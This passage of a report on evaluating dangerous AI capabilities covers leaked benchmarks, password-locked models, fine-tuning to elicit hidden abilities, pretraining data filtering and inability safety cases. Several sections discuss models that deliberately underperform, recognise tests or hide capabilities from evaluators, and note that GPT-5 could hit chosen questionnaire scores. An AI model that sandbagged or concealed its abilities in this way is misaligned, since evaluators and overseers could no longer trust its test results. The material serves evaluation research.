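Model A has memorized answers but can't use them, while Model C has learned the subject. Model B has learned the tested facts and little else, possibly from the leaked test. Its knowledge is real whatever its source, and it is dangerous if a harmful project depends mainly on those facts. Testers would need to check that the new questions are no harder than the old ones, for example by giving both sets to experts or to older models trained before the test was published.

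Evaluators could also add a set of questions in which a changed detail makes the memorised answer wrong. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an audit in which Kimi K3.1 kept following a remembered rule after the testers had edited the task to contradict it. A model that does this would give little help to a novice whose equipment or materials differ from those in a published procedure.

This method doesn't work when the published question asks for the whole procedure, because the recited answer is what a malicious user wants. Testers should count the recitation as a capability and ask how much it adds to what the user could already find. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for that comparison. Reciting a page that any search engine would have found adds little, but assembling scattered or obscure sources could add a lot.

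### Whether leakage errs on the side of caution

Leakage usually raises scores, so safety testers might see it as a harmless error. If a score is above the threshold and they have no time to write new questions, they have good reason to act on the score.

Testers have less reason to keep using a test once it has leaked. Inflated scores can cause false alarms, which delay useful models, including ones that defenders could use to find and fix security flaws. And if every new model scores 95%, testers can't tell which has become more dangerous, so they must either treat all of them as above the threshold or ignore the test.

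Leakage can also make a release look safer than it is. Developers of open models sometimes argue that a new model adds little risk because existing ones are about as capable. Suppose the new model would solve 60% of fresh tasks and the best existing model 30%. If only the existing model's training data included the test material, and this raised its score to 60%, the new model will seem no more capable.

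A model that recognises a test might also score low on purpose. When Han and colleagues asked GPT-5 to aim for particular scores on the personality questionnaires, it missed by an average of 0.1 on scales of five or six points. GPT-5 may have worked out the scoring rather than remembered it, and hitting a chosen score is much easier on a personality questionnaire than on a hacking task. But a model that knows a test's questions and marking rules could use them to fail convincingly.

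## Fine-tuning that reveals an ability and fine-tuning that teaches one

If testers suspect that a model is scoring low on purpose, or that nobody has found the right prompt, they can fine-tune it on correct answers and test it again. The new score is hard to interpret because a model that hides an ability and one that lacks it can score the same both before and after training. If the score is low after a little training, the ability may still be hidden, while a high score after a lot of training may only mean that the testers taught the model something it didn't know.

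The difference between revealing an ability and teaching one matters more when users can reach a model only through a company's website. They can't retrain the model, but they might find a prompt that brings out a hidden ability, and no prompt will bring out knowledge that only the testers' copy has. With an open-weight model, an attacker who can afford the training gets the ability either way. But the difference still affects arguments about how much risk a release adds, because if an ability came mostly from data that the testers collected, an attacker could use similar data on some other open model.

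### Abilities hidden behind a password

Researchers can study the problem by hiding an ability in a model themselves, so that they know it is there. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. Testers can use such models as positive controls for their own elicitation methods.

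In one case, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs like those of a 1-billion-parameter model unless it saw the password. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, the multiple-choice test, took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model much less to learn from than a full solution.

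The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When a mediocre model wrote the examples, the locked model did better than that model but often stayed far below its real ability, however many examples it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which testers fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise with any model that is better at a task than the people who write its examples.

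The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which requires a way to check answers but no examples. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming, where the locked model sometimes succeeded. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model that rarely solved a problem, so there were few correct answers to reward.

These locks may be unusually easy to open because the researchers added them in a short final round of training. To check, they trained very small models from scratch with the lock already in place. Unlocking those took two to four times as much data, which was still not much. The researchers had also first trained the models to be good at the hidden task, and an ability that no one has trained so directly may be harder to bring out.

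Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, built a tougher lock using circuit-breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes chosen material. On multiple-choice questions, prompting still recovered the hidden ability, but steering the model's internal activity did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it. Testers who had checked their prompts on multiple-choice questions and then relied on them for code would have badly underestimated the model's programming ability.

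### How much the training has to supply

Fine-tuning on one example can be enough to reveal an ability, because the example may only need to show the model which of its abilities to use. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could reasonably be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A model that can add needs one example to learn which kind of reply the tester wants, but a model that can't add needs many because it must also learn addition.

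Their measure, excess description length or EDL, puts this difference into bits. A model's surprise at an answer is −log₂(p), where p is the probability it gave that answer beforehand. Then, for n training examples,

EDL = total surprise on first seeing the training answers − n × average surprise at new answers after training

Suppose two models guess on a test with four options, so that each answer begins with 2 bits of surprise. The first can do the task but has misunderstood the instructions, and one example corrects this. The second has to learn the subject, and its surprise falls steadily over 1,000 examples. Both end at 0.2 bits, which means they give the right answer a probability of about 87%:

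| | Hidden ability | Missing ability |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 10 | 1,000 |
| Total surprise on first seeing the answers | 2 + 9 × 0.2 = 3.8 bits | 1,000 × 1.1 = 1,100 bits |
| n × surprise after training | 2 bits | 200 bits |
| EDL | 1.8 bits | 900 bits |

Memorising the training answers doesn't raise EDL by itself. If the answers are random, the model may learn all of them but get no better at answering new questions, and EDL stays near zero. When training reveals an ability, each further example adds less EDL than the one before, right from the start. When training teaches an ability, the amount added per example may rise at first, because the model has to cover many parts of the subject before it can handle new questions. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model multiplication in a different notation cut the information it needed for a later task by a factor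 of about 10 to 100.

Other researchers have found similarly small amounts, sometimes in different units. *Bits That Count*, which also uses EDL, reports that a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures the shortest program that reaches a given score with the model's help. A high score often required a program of megabytes or gigabytes after pretraining alone, but less than a kilobyte could be enough after post-training.

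EDL has practical limits. A model may learn the required answer format from a few examples but need thousands to learn the subject, so testers should measure surprise only on the answer itself. The result also depends on the training method, and the theory doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily.

There may be no sharp line between fine-tuning that reveals an ability and fine-tuning that teaches one. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took many snapshots of models during pretraining and fine-tuned them on school mathematics and MMLU. Fine-tuning let weaker snapshots beat chance, and using more examples let even weaker ones do so, with no clear point where revealing ended and teaching began. In some cases, the researchers used this pattern to predict when models with up to four times as much pretraining compute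 would begin to succeed without fine-tuning. A good score after fine-tuning may therefore be an early warning about the next model, even if it overstates what users can do with the current one.

### Gains outside the training examples

Testers can also check whether scores rise on tasks unlike the training examples. Fine-tuning that removes a general tendency to give bad answers should raise scores in many subjects, while fine-tuning that teaches one subject should raise them mostly in that subject. In the password experiments, training on one area of mathematics restored performance in the others almost completely. When programming and mathematics were both locked, training on either one also raised scores on the other, and some of this transfer remained when different subjects had different passwords.

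Transfer to other tasks is weaker evidence that fine-tuning revealed an existing ability than it seems, because new learning also transfers, as when learning algebra improves a pupil's physics. The absence of transfer doesn't prove that training taught the ability, since a model can be locked on only some subjects. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on a subject outside the locked ones was not very effective at restoring performance on those that were locked. This is a problem for testers who hope to avoid hazardous material by fine-tuning on harmless tasks, because a model might hold back only on the hazardous ones.

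### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss to find the highest score an attacker could reach, so they had no reason to separate revealing an ability from teaching one. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Even $1 million is a large budget, enough at $4 an hour to pay for about 12% of the 2.1 million H100 hours OpenAI used to train the larger gpt-oss model.

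The team made one version that differed from the original only in that it no longer refused requests. For the biology version, they also trained the model to search the web as it reasoned and gave it a mixture of public and private biology questions. In early results, this version was furthest behind experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, so they added training on that skill.

They tested it on four sets of biology questions kept out of training. For one set, scientists wrote down procedures they had used in their own laboratories that were not online, so leaked answers are unlikely. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests.

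The main comparison was with OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its High threshold. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four tests and did worse on the other three. On SecureBio's tests the two were about equal, and gpt-oss was 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, an open model, with web access. In OpenAI's own tests, its lead over the open models was mostly small or within the margin of error, except on the test built from unpublished procedures, where gpt-oss was clearly ahead even before retraining.

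For cybersecurity, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and used a separate set to decide when to stop training. Its score on the professional challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. Every model failed completely in the cyber ranges unless it got hints.

The contrast between biology and cybersecurity suggests that the retraining revealed more ability than it taught. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and adding web browsing. Neither could help much in cybersecurity, where gpt-oss had not been refusing and browsing found something useful only 4% of the time. Its failures there were mostly general, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, though, that further pretraining on the filtered biology documents could add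 knowledge that reinforcement learning did not.

They also tried majority voting, which takes the most common answer from many copies of the model, but it didn't raise the score on a multiple-choice biology test. Voting helps only with occasional mistakes. Suppose a model gets one question right 60% of the time and another right 40% of the time, always choosing the same wrong answer when it misses. Its average score is 50%. With enough votes, it will almost always get the first right and the second wrong, so its score will still be about 50%. In cybersecurity, other methods, including imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, added no more than four points.

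Two things make the biology results harder to interpret. First, the training questions included the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP and the biology part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Training on these may have made the model better at multiple-choice tests as well as at biology. Second, the other open models in the comparison were not retrained this way, so gpt-oss's small lead over them might disappear or reverse if they were.

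### Models that never read the material

A developer can also remove hazardous subjects from the pretraining data to try to leave no hidden ability for fine-tuning to reveal. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, and also cut several biology datasets by about half. To see what difference the cut made, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general scores but whose biology data hadn't undergone the same cut. After both had been trained not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as would be expected from its general ability.

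This is only weak evidence against filtering. A fact that appeared in 100 documents would still appear in about 50 if the data were halved, and the two models may differ in other ways.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner experiment in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents that contained terms associated with biological threats. The stronger filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. They measured the effect with WMDP's biology questions. A model can score 46% on these by always picking the longest of the four options, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never saw the options together. On that version the filtered models scored about as well as guessing, and their general knowledge didn't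 noticeably suffer.

The researchers also suppressed the unfiltered model's biology knowledge with circuit-breaking, so they could compare a model with a hidden ability to the filtered models, which had never learned the subject. They then trained all of them on scientific papers about the missing biology, for up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights) and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models whose knowledge was suppressed after they had learned it.

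The most convincing result came from fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, which quickly restored the circuit-broken models' biology scores but did not raise the filtered models' scores. The text can hardly have taught the answers, so the circuit-broken models must already have contained them. Testers could run the same check, without hazardous data, on any model they can fine-tune. A higher score would be good evidence of a hidden ability, but an unchanged score would be weaker evidence that there is none, since some methods of suppressing an ability might withstand the training.

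Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. When a prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it. A test without web access would therefore measure what these models had learned, but not what a user with a search engine could get from them.

### The cost of relearning

One way to measure what a model lacks is how much fine-tuning it needs to reach a chosen score. By that measure, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are less secure than the comparison with circuit-breaking suggests. The 305 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the original training. The researchers themselves doubt that this is much of a barrier, because anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate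 that someone with suitable data could undo the filtering they studied for under $100.

Their own experiment used models that learn from protein sequences in roughly the way that language models learn from text. They trained pairs of models that were identical except that one had seen no viral proteins. Then they trained the filtered model on the missing sequences until it matched its twin. The table shows the cost for one large group of viral proteins. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ computer operations. The last column, and the dollar figures for the two smaller models, are rough calculations from the published results:

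| Weights | Computation to catch up (exaFLOPs) | Cost | Share of original training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | About $1 | 0.1–0.2% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | About $14 | 0.3–0.4% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 0.2–0.4% |

These models had never seen viral proteins in training, yet the largest caught up for less than $80. A low cost alone therefore doesn't show that an ability was hidden. Testers also need to know what the same training does for a comparable model that lacks the ability. If the model they are testing reaches 60% after 50 examples and the comparison model needs 5,000, most of the ability was probably there already. If both need about 5,000, the training probably taught most of it.

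In the protein experiment, most of the gain from fine-tuning came from getting better at the task in general. The researchers trained the filtered 3-billion-weight model to predict the effects of mutations, using only non-viral proteins. Its accuracy on viral proteins rose by 63% of the distance to the unfiltered model's original level. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same training, and the gap between the two shrank by only about a fifth. Without that comparison, the filtered model's gain could be mistaken for a hidden ability coming back.

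Developers of the largest models can't afford to train a second version of each one on filtered data. They might instead compare the model with an early snapshot from the same training run, but the snapshot would be weaker at everything, so it might learn slowly even if it had the relevant knowledge. Comparing smaller filtered and unfiltered models would be fairer, but the table shows that the amount of fine-tuning needed changes with model size.

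Another measure of missing ability is how much computation an ordinary model would need to reach the filtered model's level. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) estimates this by training unfiltered models of several sizes and fitting a curve to their results. Using a similar method, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that removing individual tokens on a subject set their largest model back by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing whole documents. These factors measure how much the model missed, which may be very different from how much computation it would take to put it back. Someone without the missing data might need thousands of times as much computation to make up for it, while someone with the data might need a few dollars' worth.

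The data can also cost far more than the computation. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP questions and training documents cost more than $200,000 to create, thousands of times the price of the computing needed to train on them. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, but an attacker might have to pay experts to produce examples of laboratory skills that nobody has written down. Testers who already own such examples will underestimate the cost if they count only computing time.

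## What a failed attempt to elicit a capability proves

Testers may prompt a model, give it tools and fine-tune it, and still not get it to do a dangerous task. The developer will usually want to conclude that the model can't do the task for anyone. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected early safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, to rely on it, but did not expect it to remain their main focus. The argument has four premises:

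1. The testers worked hard to get the model to do the test tasks, and it failed.
2. No likely user will work harder or have better methods.
3. A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real ones.
4. The model was not holding back.

If all four are true, the model lacks the dangerous capability, at least for its likely users. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives a stricter version, which requires the model to fail even after fine-tuning on the tasks and to stay incapable throughout its use, even if it learns or people modify it. A low score shows only that the model failed, so everything else needs separate evidence.

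### Whether the testers tried hard enough

GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error) in the cybersecurity benchmark CyberSecEval 2. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them in single attempts and 100% when it could retry. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, use this case to argue that tests can establish a minimum for what a model can do but not a maximum, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have reached its best performance. *The Singapore Consensus* likewise concludes that tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability.

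One reply is that testers need only put in as much effort as the threat calls for, even if that falls short of the model's best possible performance. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which works through an inability argument for cyberattacks, accepts limited elicitation when the concern is unsophisticated attackers. For sophisticated ones, it expects testers to keep improving their prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until the model stops making spurious mistakes and further work adds little. The rule is sensible, but scores can level off because the testers have run out of ideas. A team that had spent months refining the original CyberSecEval prompts might have seen its score level off far below 71%.

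Developers don't always say whose elicitation effort they are trying to match. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one framework half marks on this point. The framework commits the developer to using prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools, but doesn't connect them to what likely attackers would do.

### Whether someone else could do better

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two upper limits that testers may want to estimate. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that people could get out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. Generalisation-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerously the model might act in deployment if something it encounters triggers the behaviour, even if no user intends it.

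In human-bounding elicitation, a red team of testers plays the part of the real attackers. The testers must show that the red team is at least as capable as those attackers, which Redwood Research describes as a comparison of labour and skills. For example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people than all the likely lone terrorists combined, and each contractor is probably more skilled. Testers can support this claim with ordinary evidence about hours, qualifications and budgets, without knowing the upper limit of the model's capability.

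Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers' failure to elicit a capability could in principle show that people trying to misuse the model would fail too, though they think current tests fall well short of this. Testers can gain an advantage over users by testing a version of the model without safety training, or by fine-tuning it when users can't. They lose that advantage if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. A government may also have better material than the testers, such as a private database of software flaws, and outsiders can't easily judge the government's skill because the relevant information is secret.

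Evaluators and attackers may differ in token budget as well as skill. AISI found that raising the budget on cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical sophistication from the operator. An unskilled attacker with a large token budget could therefore get further than an expert red team with a small one.

The comparison also goes out of date, because the red team works before release, while users can keep trying for years with whatever methods other people publish. Increasingly, other AI models can do this work for them. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini built itself a scaffold that raised its score on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs by 0.17 to 0.22. Scaffolds built by stronger models raised it by as much as 0.31 on one platform. The best scaffolds fixed partly different mistakes, and together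 they fixed 97% of the model's original errors. One team's best scaffold may therefore miss successes that several teams would find between them.

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) found that, among models released over eight months, newer ones were steadily better at improving scaffolds. But the gains depended on the starting scaffold. On Terminal-Bench, the average normalised gain was 0.31 from an almost empty scaffold and only 0.02 from OpenCode, an existing coding agent. Good elicitation before release probably leaves less improvement for later users to find, though it can't rule out a large later gain like Naptime's.

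Redwood Research suggests treating deployment as a series of short periods in which elicitation methods stay fixed, and repeating the tests as methods improve. This works if the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it after a bad result. Once the weights are public, the developer can't undo the release if new tests reveal a danger, so the argument made before release has to allow for years of future improvements in elicitation.

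### Whether the test tasks stand for the real ones

In a published inability argument, Google DeepMind claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because it lacked either the necessary stealth or the necessary situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the argument that took about four person-months.

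Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one problem, in which the model must notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model could also fail them because it gives up early or uses its tools badly. Most of the tests took place in single sessions, so they would miss awareness that builds up through memory. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported Google DeepMind's conclusion.

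The reviewers concluded that the results were moderate evidence that the model couldn't reliably do these tasks, and weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment. They applied the standards of a release decision, although it was unclear whether Google DeepMind had used the argument for one. Under a more lenient standard, the evidence for the second conclusion would still be weaker than for the first, because the difference depends on how closely the tasks resemble deployment.

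Even a broad set of tasks can leave out a condition that is common in real use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers test mostly on clear roads and a customer drives in a snowy region. Suppose the dangerous condition appears in a fraction ε of test prompts and δ of real ones, and L is how much more harm the model does when it appears. If testers draw m prompts at random, their average error in estimating the harm is at least

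(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

for a model that is equally likely to be the dangerous one or a safe one that behaves identically whenever the condition is absent. If the condition appears in one test prompt in 10,000 but half of real ones, and always leads to harm, then after 1,000 prompts the error is at least 11 percentage points. Testers would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of meeting the condition even once.

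Engineers who think of snow can go and drive in it, so the formula mainly describes conditions nobody has thought of. Srivastava gets a similarly large error for testers who choose each prompt based on earlier answers only by assuming that the trigger depends on a secret, much like a cryptographic key.

### What the model might do unprompted

Comparing testers' labour and skill with other people's does not help with generalisation-bounding elicitation, because a model acting on its own might use its abilities better than any human red team could. Testers therefore need a modified copy of the model, usually one they have fine-tuned on similar tasks, that acts at least as dangerously as the original might in deployment.

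Concluding that a model lacks a capability because fine-tuning failed to elicit it requires two further assumptions. Whatever makes the model underperform on the test must also affect it on the training tasks, and training must remove it. Fine-tuning has recovered most of the abilities that researchers deliberately hid in models, but Redwood Research points out that it can also fail for ordinary reasons. For example, training on human examples may teach a model to work in a way that doesn't suit it. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent trained to imitate those experts might do worse than one that found its own approach.

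A model may also underperform deliberately. That would affect both kinds of elicitation, because a red team would then be measuring what the model chose to show.

### How much a null result should change a belief

A null result, in which testers look for a capability and don't find it, rarely settles the matter, but it can still be good evidence. How good depends on three numbers. The prior, p, is the probability before the test that the model has the capability. The detection rate, q₁, is how often the procedure finds the capability in models that have it. The false-alarm rate, q₀, is how often it seems to find the capability in models that lack it, for instance because they have memorised leaked answers. After a null result,

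P(capable) = p(1 − q₁) / [p(1 − q₁) + (1 − p)(1 − q₀)]

Suppose the probability p that a model has the capability is 0.2 and the false-positive rate q₀ is 0.05. Of 1,000 such models, 200 have the capability and 800 don't. A procedure with a detection rate of 0.9 misses 20 of the 200 and correctly finds nothing in 760 of the 800. Of the 780 models with a null result, 20 have the capability, or about 3%. If the detection rate is 0.4, the procedure misses 120 capable models, and the share rises to 120 of 880, or about 14%.

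| Detection rate | Capable after a null result, prior 20% | Capable after a null result, prior 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 10% |
| 40% | 14% | 39% |
| 5% | 20% | 50% |

In the last row, the procedure is no more likely to find the capability in a model that has it than in one that doesn't, so a failed attempt doesn't change the probability that the model has it. False alarms also make a failure less informative. If leaked answers raised the false-alarm rate q₀ to 0.85, a failed attempt would leave a 14% chance that the model has the capability, even with a detection rate of 0.9.

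Barnett and Thiergart are right that a null result can't establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities, but lowering the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 3% is a large change. Whether 3% is low enough depends on the stakes. Under a rule Kaur derives, someone who thinks releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one should release only if the probability is below about 1%.

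### Estimating the detection rate

Testers can estimate q₁ with positive controls, which are models known to have the capability. They run the same procedure on the controls, ideally without telling the people doing the elicitation which models are controls, and count how often it finds the capability. Kaur notes that developers routinely build suitable models but almost never report the detection rate.

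A few controls give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the procedure finds the capability in nine out of ten controls, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. With the same prior and false-alarm rate as before, a detection rate of 56% would leave a 10% chance that the new model is capable after a failed attempt.

The estimate may also be too high for a new model. Testers know that a control has the capability because someone has already elicited it or because they put it there themselves, so controls tend to have abilities that are easy to elicit. The new model might need a different scaffold, or might recognise the test and behave differently. A positive control is most informative when the procedure fails to detect its capability, because the procedure's negative results on other models then provide little reassurance.

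### How many attempts count as evidence

Repeating a test adds evidence only if the attempts are independent. If five independent campaigns, each with a detection rate of 0.4, all found nothing, the 20% prior would fall to about 2.5%. If all five teams used the same inadequate scaffold, the probability might stay close to the 14% that remains after one failed campaign. Kaur therefore counts 100 prompts as one attempt when an expert adapts each prompt to the last answer. A second attempt would need a fresh start, with a different person or random seed.

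For fixed lists of prompts, Kaur calculates how many are needed to tell a harm rate from one half as high. The table gives the number of prompts, all with harmless answers, that would shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of two or ten:

| Higher harm rate | Prompts to shift the odds twofold | Prompts to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
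| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

Kaur's two theorems show that, with at most 100,000 prompts, a test that finds no harmful answers can shift the odds twofold if the higher rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000, but not if it is below. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is therefore large enough for common kinds of harm. But a model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers on it.

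The theorems assume a fixed rule for what counts as harm and roughly independent prompts. Real benchmarks often contain many versions of the same request, which makes them less informative than their size suggests. The harm rates are also assumed, because few developers publish measured ones. The boundary applies to tests that poorly distinguish dangerous models from acceptable ones. By Kaur's calculation, one skilled campaign that succeeds on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Those percentages are illustrative, and a real campaign would need positive controls to support them.

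### A floor but not a ceiling

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that no number of failed prompts can show that a model is unable to tell two inputs apart, unless the model is cooperating. The theory describes a tester and a model by which inputs each can tell apart. A model that can't tell an 8 from a 3 must answer both in the same way, so it will fail if the tester asks about each and the right answers differ. Success therefore proves that the model can tell them apart, but a model with that ability can still answer as if it lacked it.

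The same reasoning applies to whole patterns of behaviour. If a model can make every distinction that a weaker model makes, some way of answering would reproduce the weaker model's behaviour exactly, and a tester who sees only behaviour could not tell the two apart. Mahran concludes that a safety case based on behaviour alone has to assume the model's cooperation. Low scores therefore can't be used to show that a model was not holding back, because they are evidence of low capability only if it was not.

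The proof shows that a perfect imitation exists, but it doesn't show that a real model would attempt one or could work out how. It also assumes that the model keeps no memory between tests and that it tells any two inputs apart either always or never, whereas real models confuse some inputs only some of the time. Telling inputs apart also takes much less than competence, since a program that copies its input can distinguish every input from every other but can't write an exploit.

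The theorem doesn't cover fine-tuning because fine-tuning changes the model, so it can expose an ability that no amount of questioning would have revealed. If it exposes nothing, testers have a second null result and need to estimate fine-tuning's detection rate separately.

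## Reporting and adjustment rules for capability thresholds

Outsiders can judge a low score only if they know how hard the testers tried and what the model had already seen. The safety policies of the leading AI developers say little about how much of this a developer must report.

### What current rules require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains the two numbers from its first version, published in 2023, which called for testers to use 1% of compute for elicitation and to keep a sixfold buffer between current models and a capability threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both with general requirements to match the efforts of likely adversaries and to estimate informally how further research would raise scores, explaining that specific methods go out of date. Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, 2026, has no rule on elicitation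 or leaked questions. The company instead commits to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to publish a report with its evaluation results every three to six months.

Numerical requirements make failures easier to notice, because nobody could show that a developer had fallen short of "significant effort". On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) records that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that some omitted basic techniques such as keeping the best of several answers. The company considered the risk of serious under-elicitation low.

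Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to seeking "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" for each threat. Google says evaluations should be conservative because others may work much harder on elicitation than its own testers. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google does. The framework also has alert thresholds, which Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, describes as marginally below the capability thresholds. Google doesn't quantify elicitation effort or the gap between the two kinds of threshold, and its rules for assessing models don't mention leaked questions. Its practice may go further than its rules, since its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation for cybersecurity and manipulation.

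OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability evaluations.

Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice to demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use elicitation that is at least state of the art, minimises under-elicitation and deception by the model, and matches both the abilities of likely attackers and the expected use. The code's examples include fine-tuning, scaffolds and changes to the compute for each attempt. Unlike a fixed number, a "state of the art" standard doesn't go out of date, but people can disagree about what the state of the art is.

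California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to be vague, because it would be harder to prove that a developer broke a promise to use "appropriate" scaffolding than a promise to spend $10,000 on each task.

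### What developers and researchers leave out

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025 on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would have scored 54%. On risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, the same company would have scored only 39%, so companies would still score low in this area if they copied each other's best commitments. The scores measure written commitments, not practice, and they predate Anthropic's and Google's 2026 revisions.

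METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that only seven of 12 published policies covered elicitation, counting a version of Anthropic's policy from before its 2026 rewrite. Test reports were also incomplete. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that one developer reported the best of 12 attempts on hacking challenges, often a single attempt on tests of self-improvement, and the most common of 32 answers on some biology questions. Another said it allowed five attempts on a long-answer virology test. The others gave no comparable details or reported no tests.

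Academic papers leave out even simpler facts. Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models, mostly in fields such as medicine, law and education. Only 18.4% of the full texts stated when the evaluation took place, and only 21.2% of those about reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Yet the researchers estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

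A missing date can change the conclusion. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the tested models trailed the best public model at the time, on an index where Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are about 8 points apart. The median gap was 10.5 points when they estimated the missing dates, but 3.5 points among papers that stated the date. Researchers who are careful enough to state the date may also test newer models, so the difference doesn't prove that the estimates were wrong. The audit proposes a 13-item checklist for authors. Few of the papers were dangerous-capability evaluations, but a safety report that left out the same facts would be just as hard to interpret.

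### A rule from educational testing

Under Standard 1.7 of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, anyone who claims that coaching barely affects test scores, or decisions based on them, should document how much coaching changes the scores.

The College Board collected evidence of this kind for the SAT in the early 1980s. Donald Powers and Donald Alderman sent a randomly chosen group of candidates an early copy of a booklet with advice and a full practice test. The group scored about 8 points higher in mathematics than similar candidates who didn't get the booklet, but its verbal scores were not significantly different.

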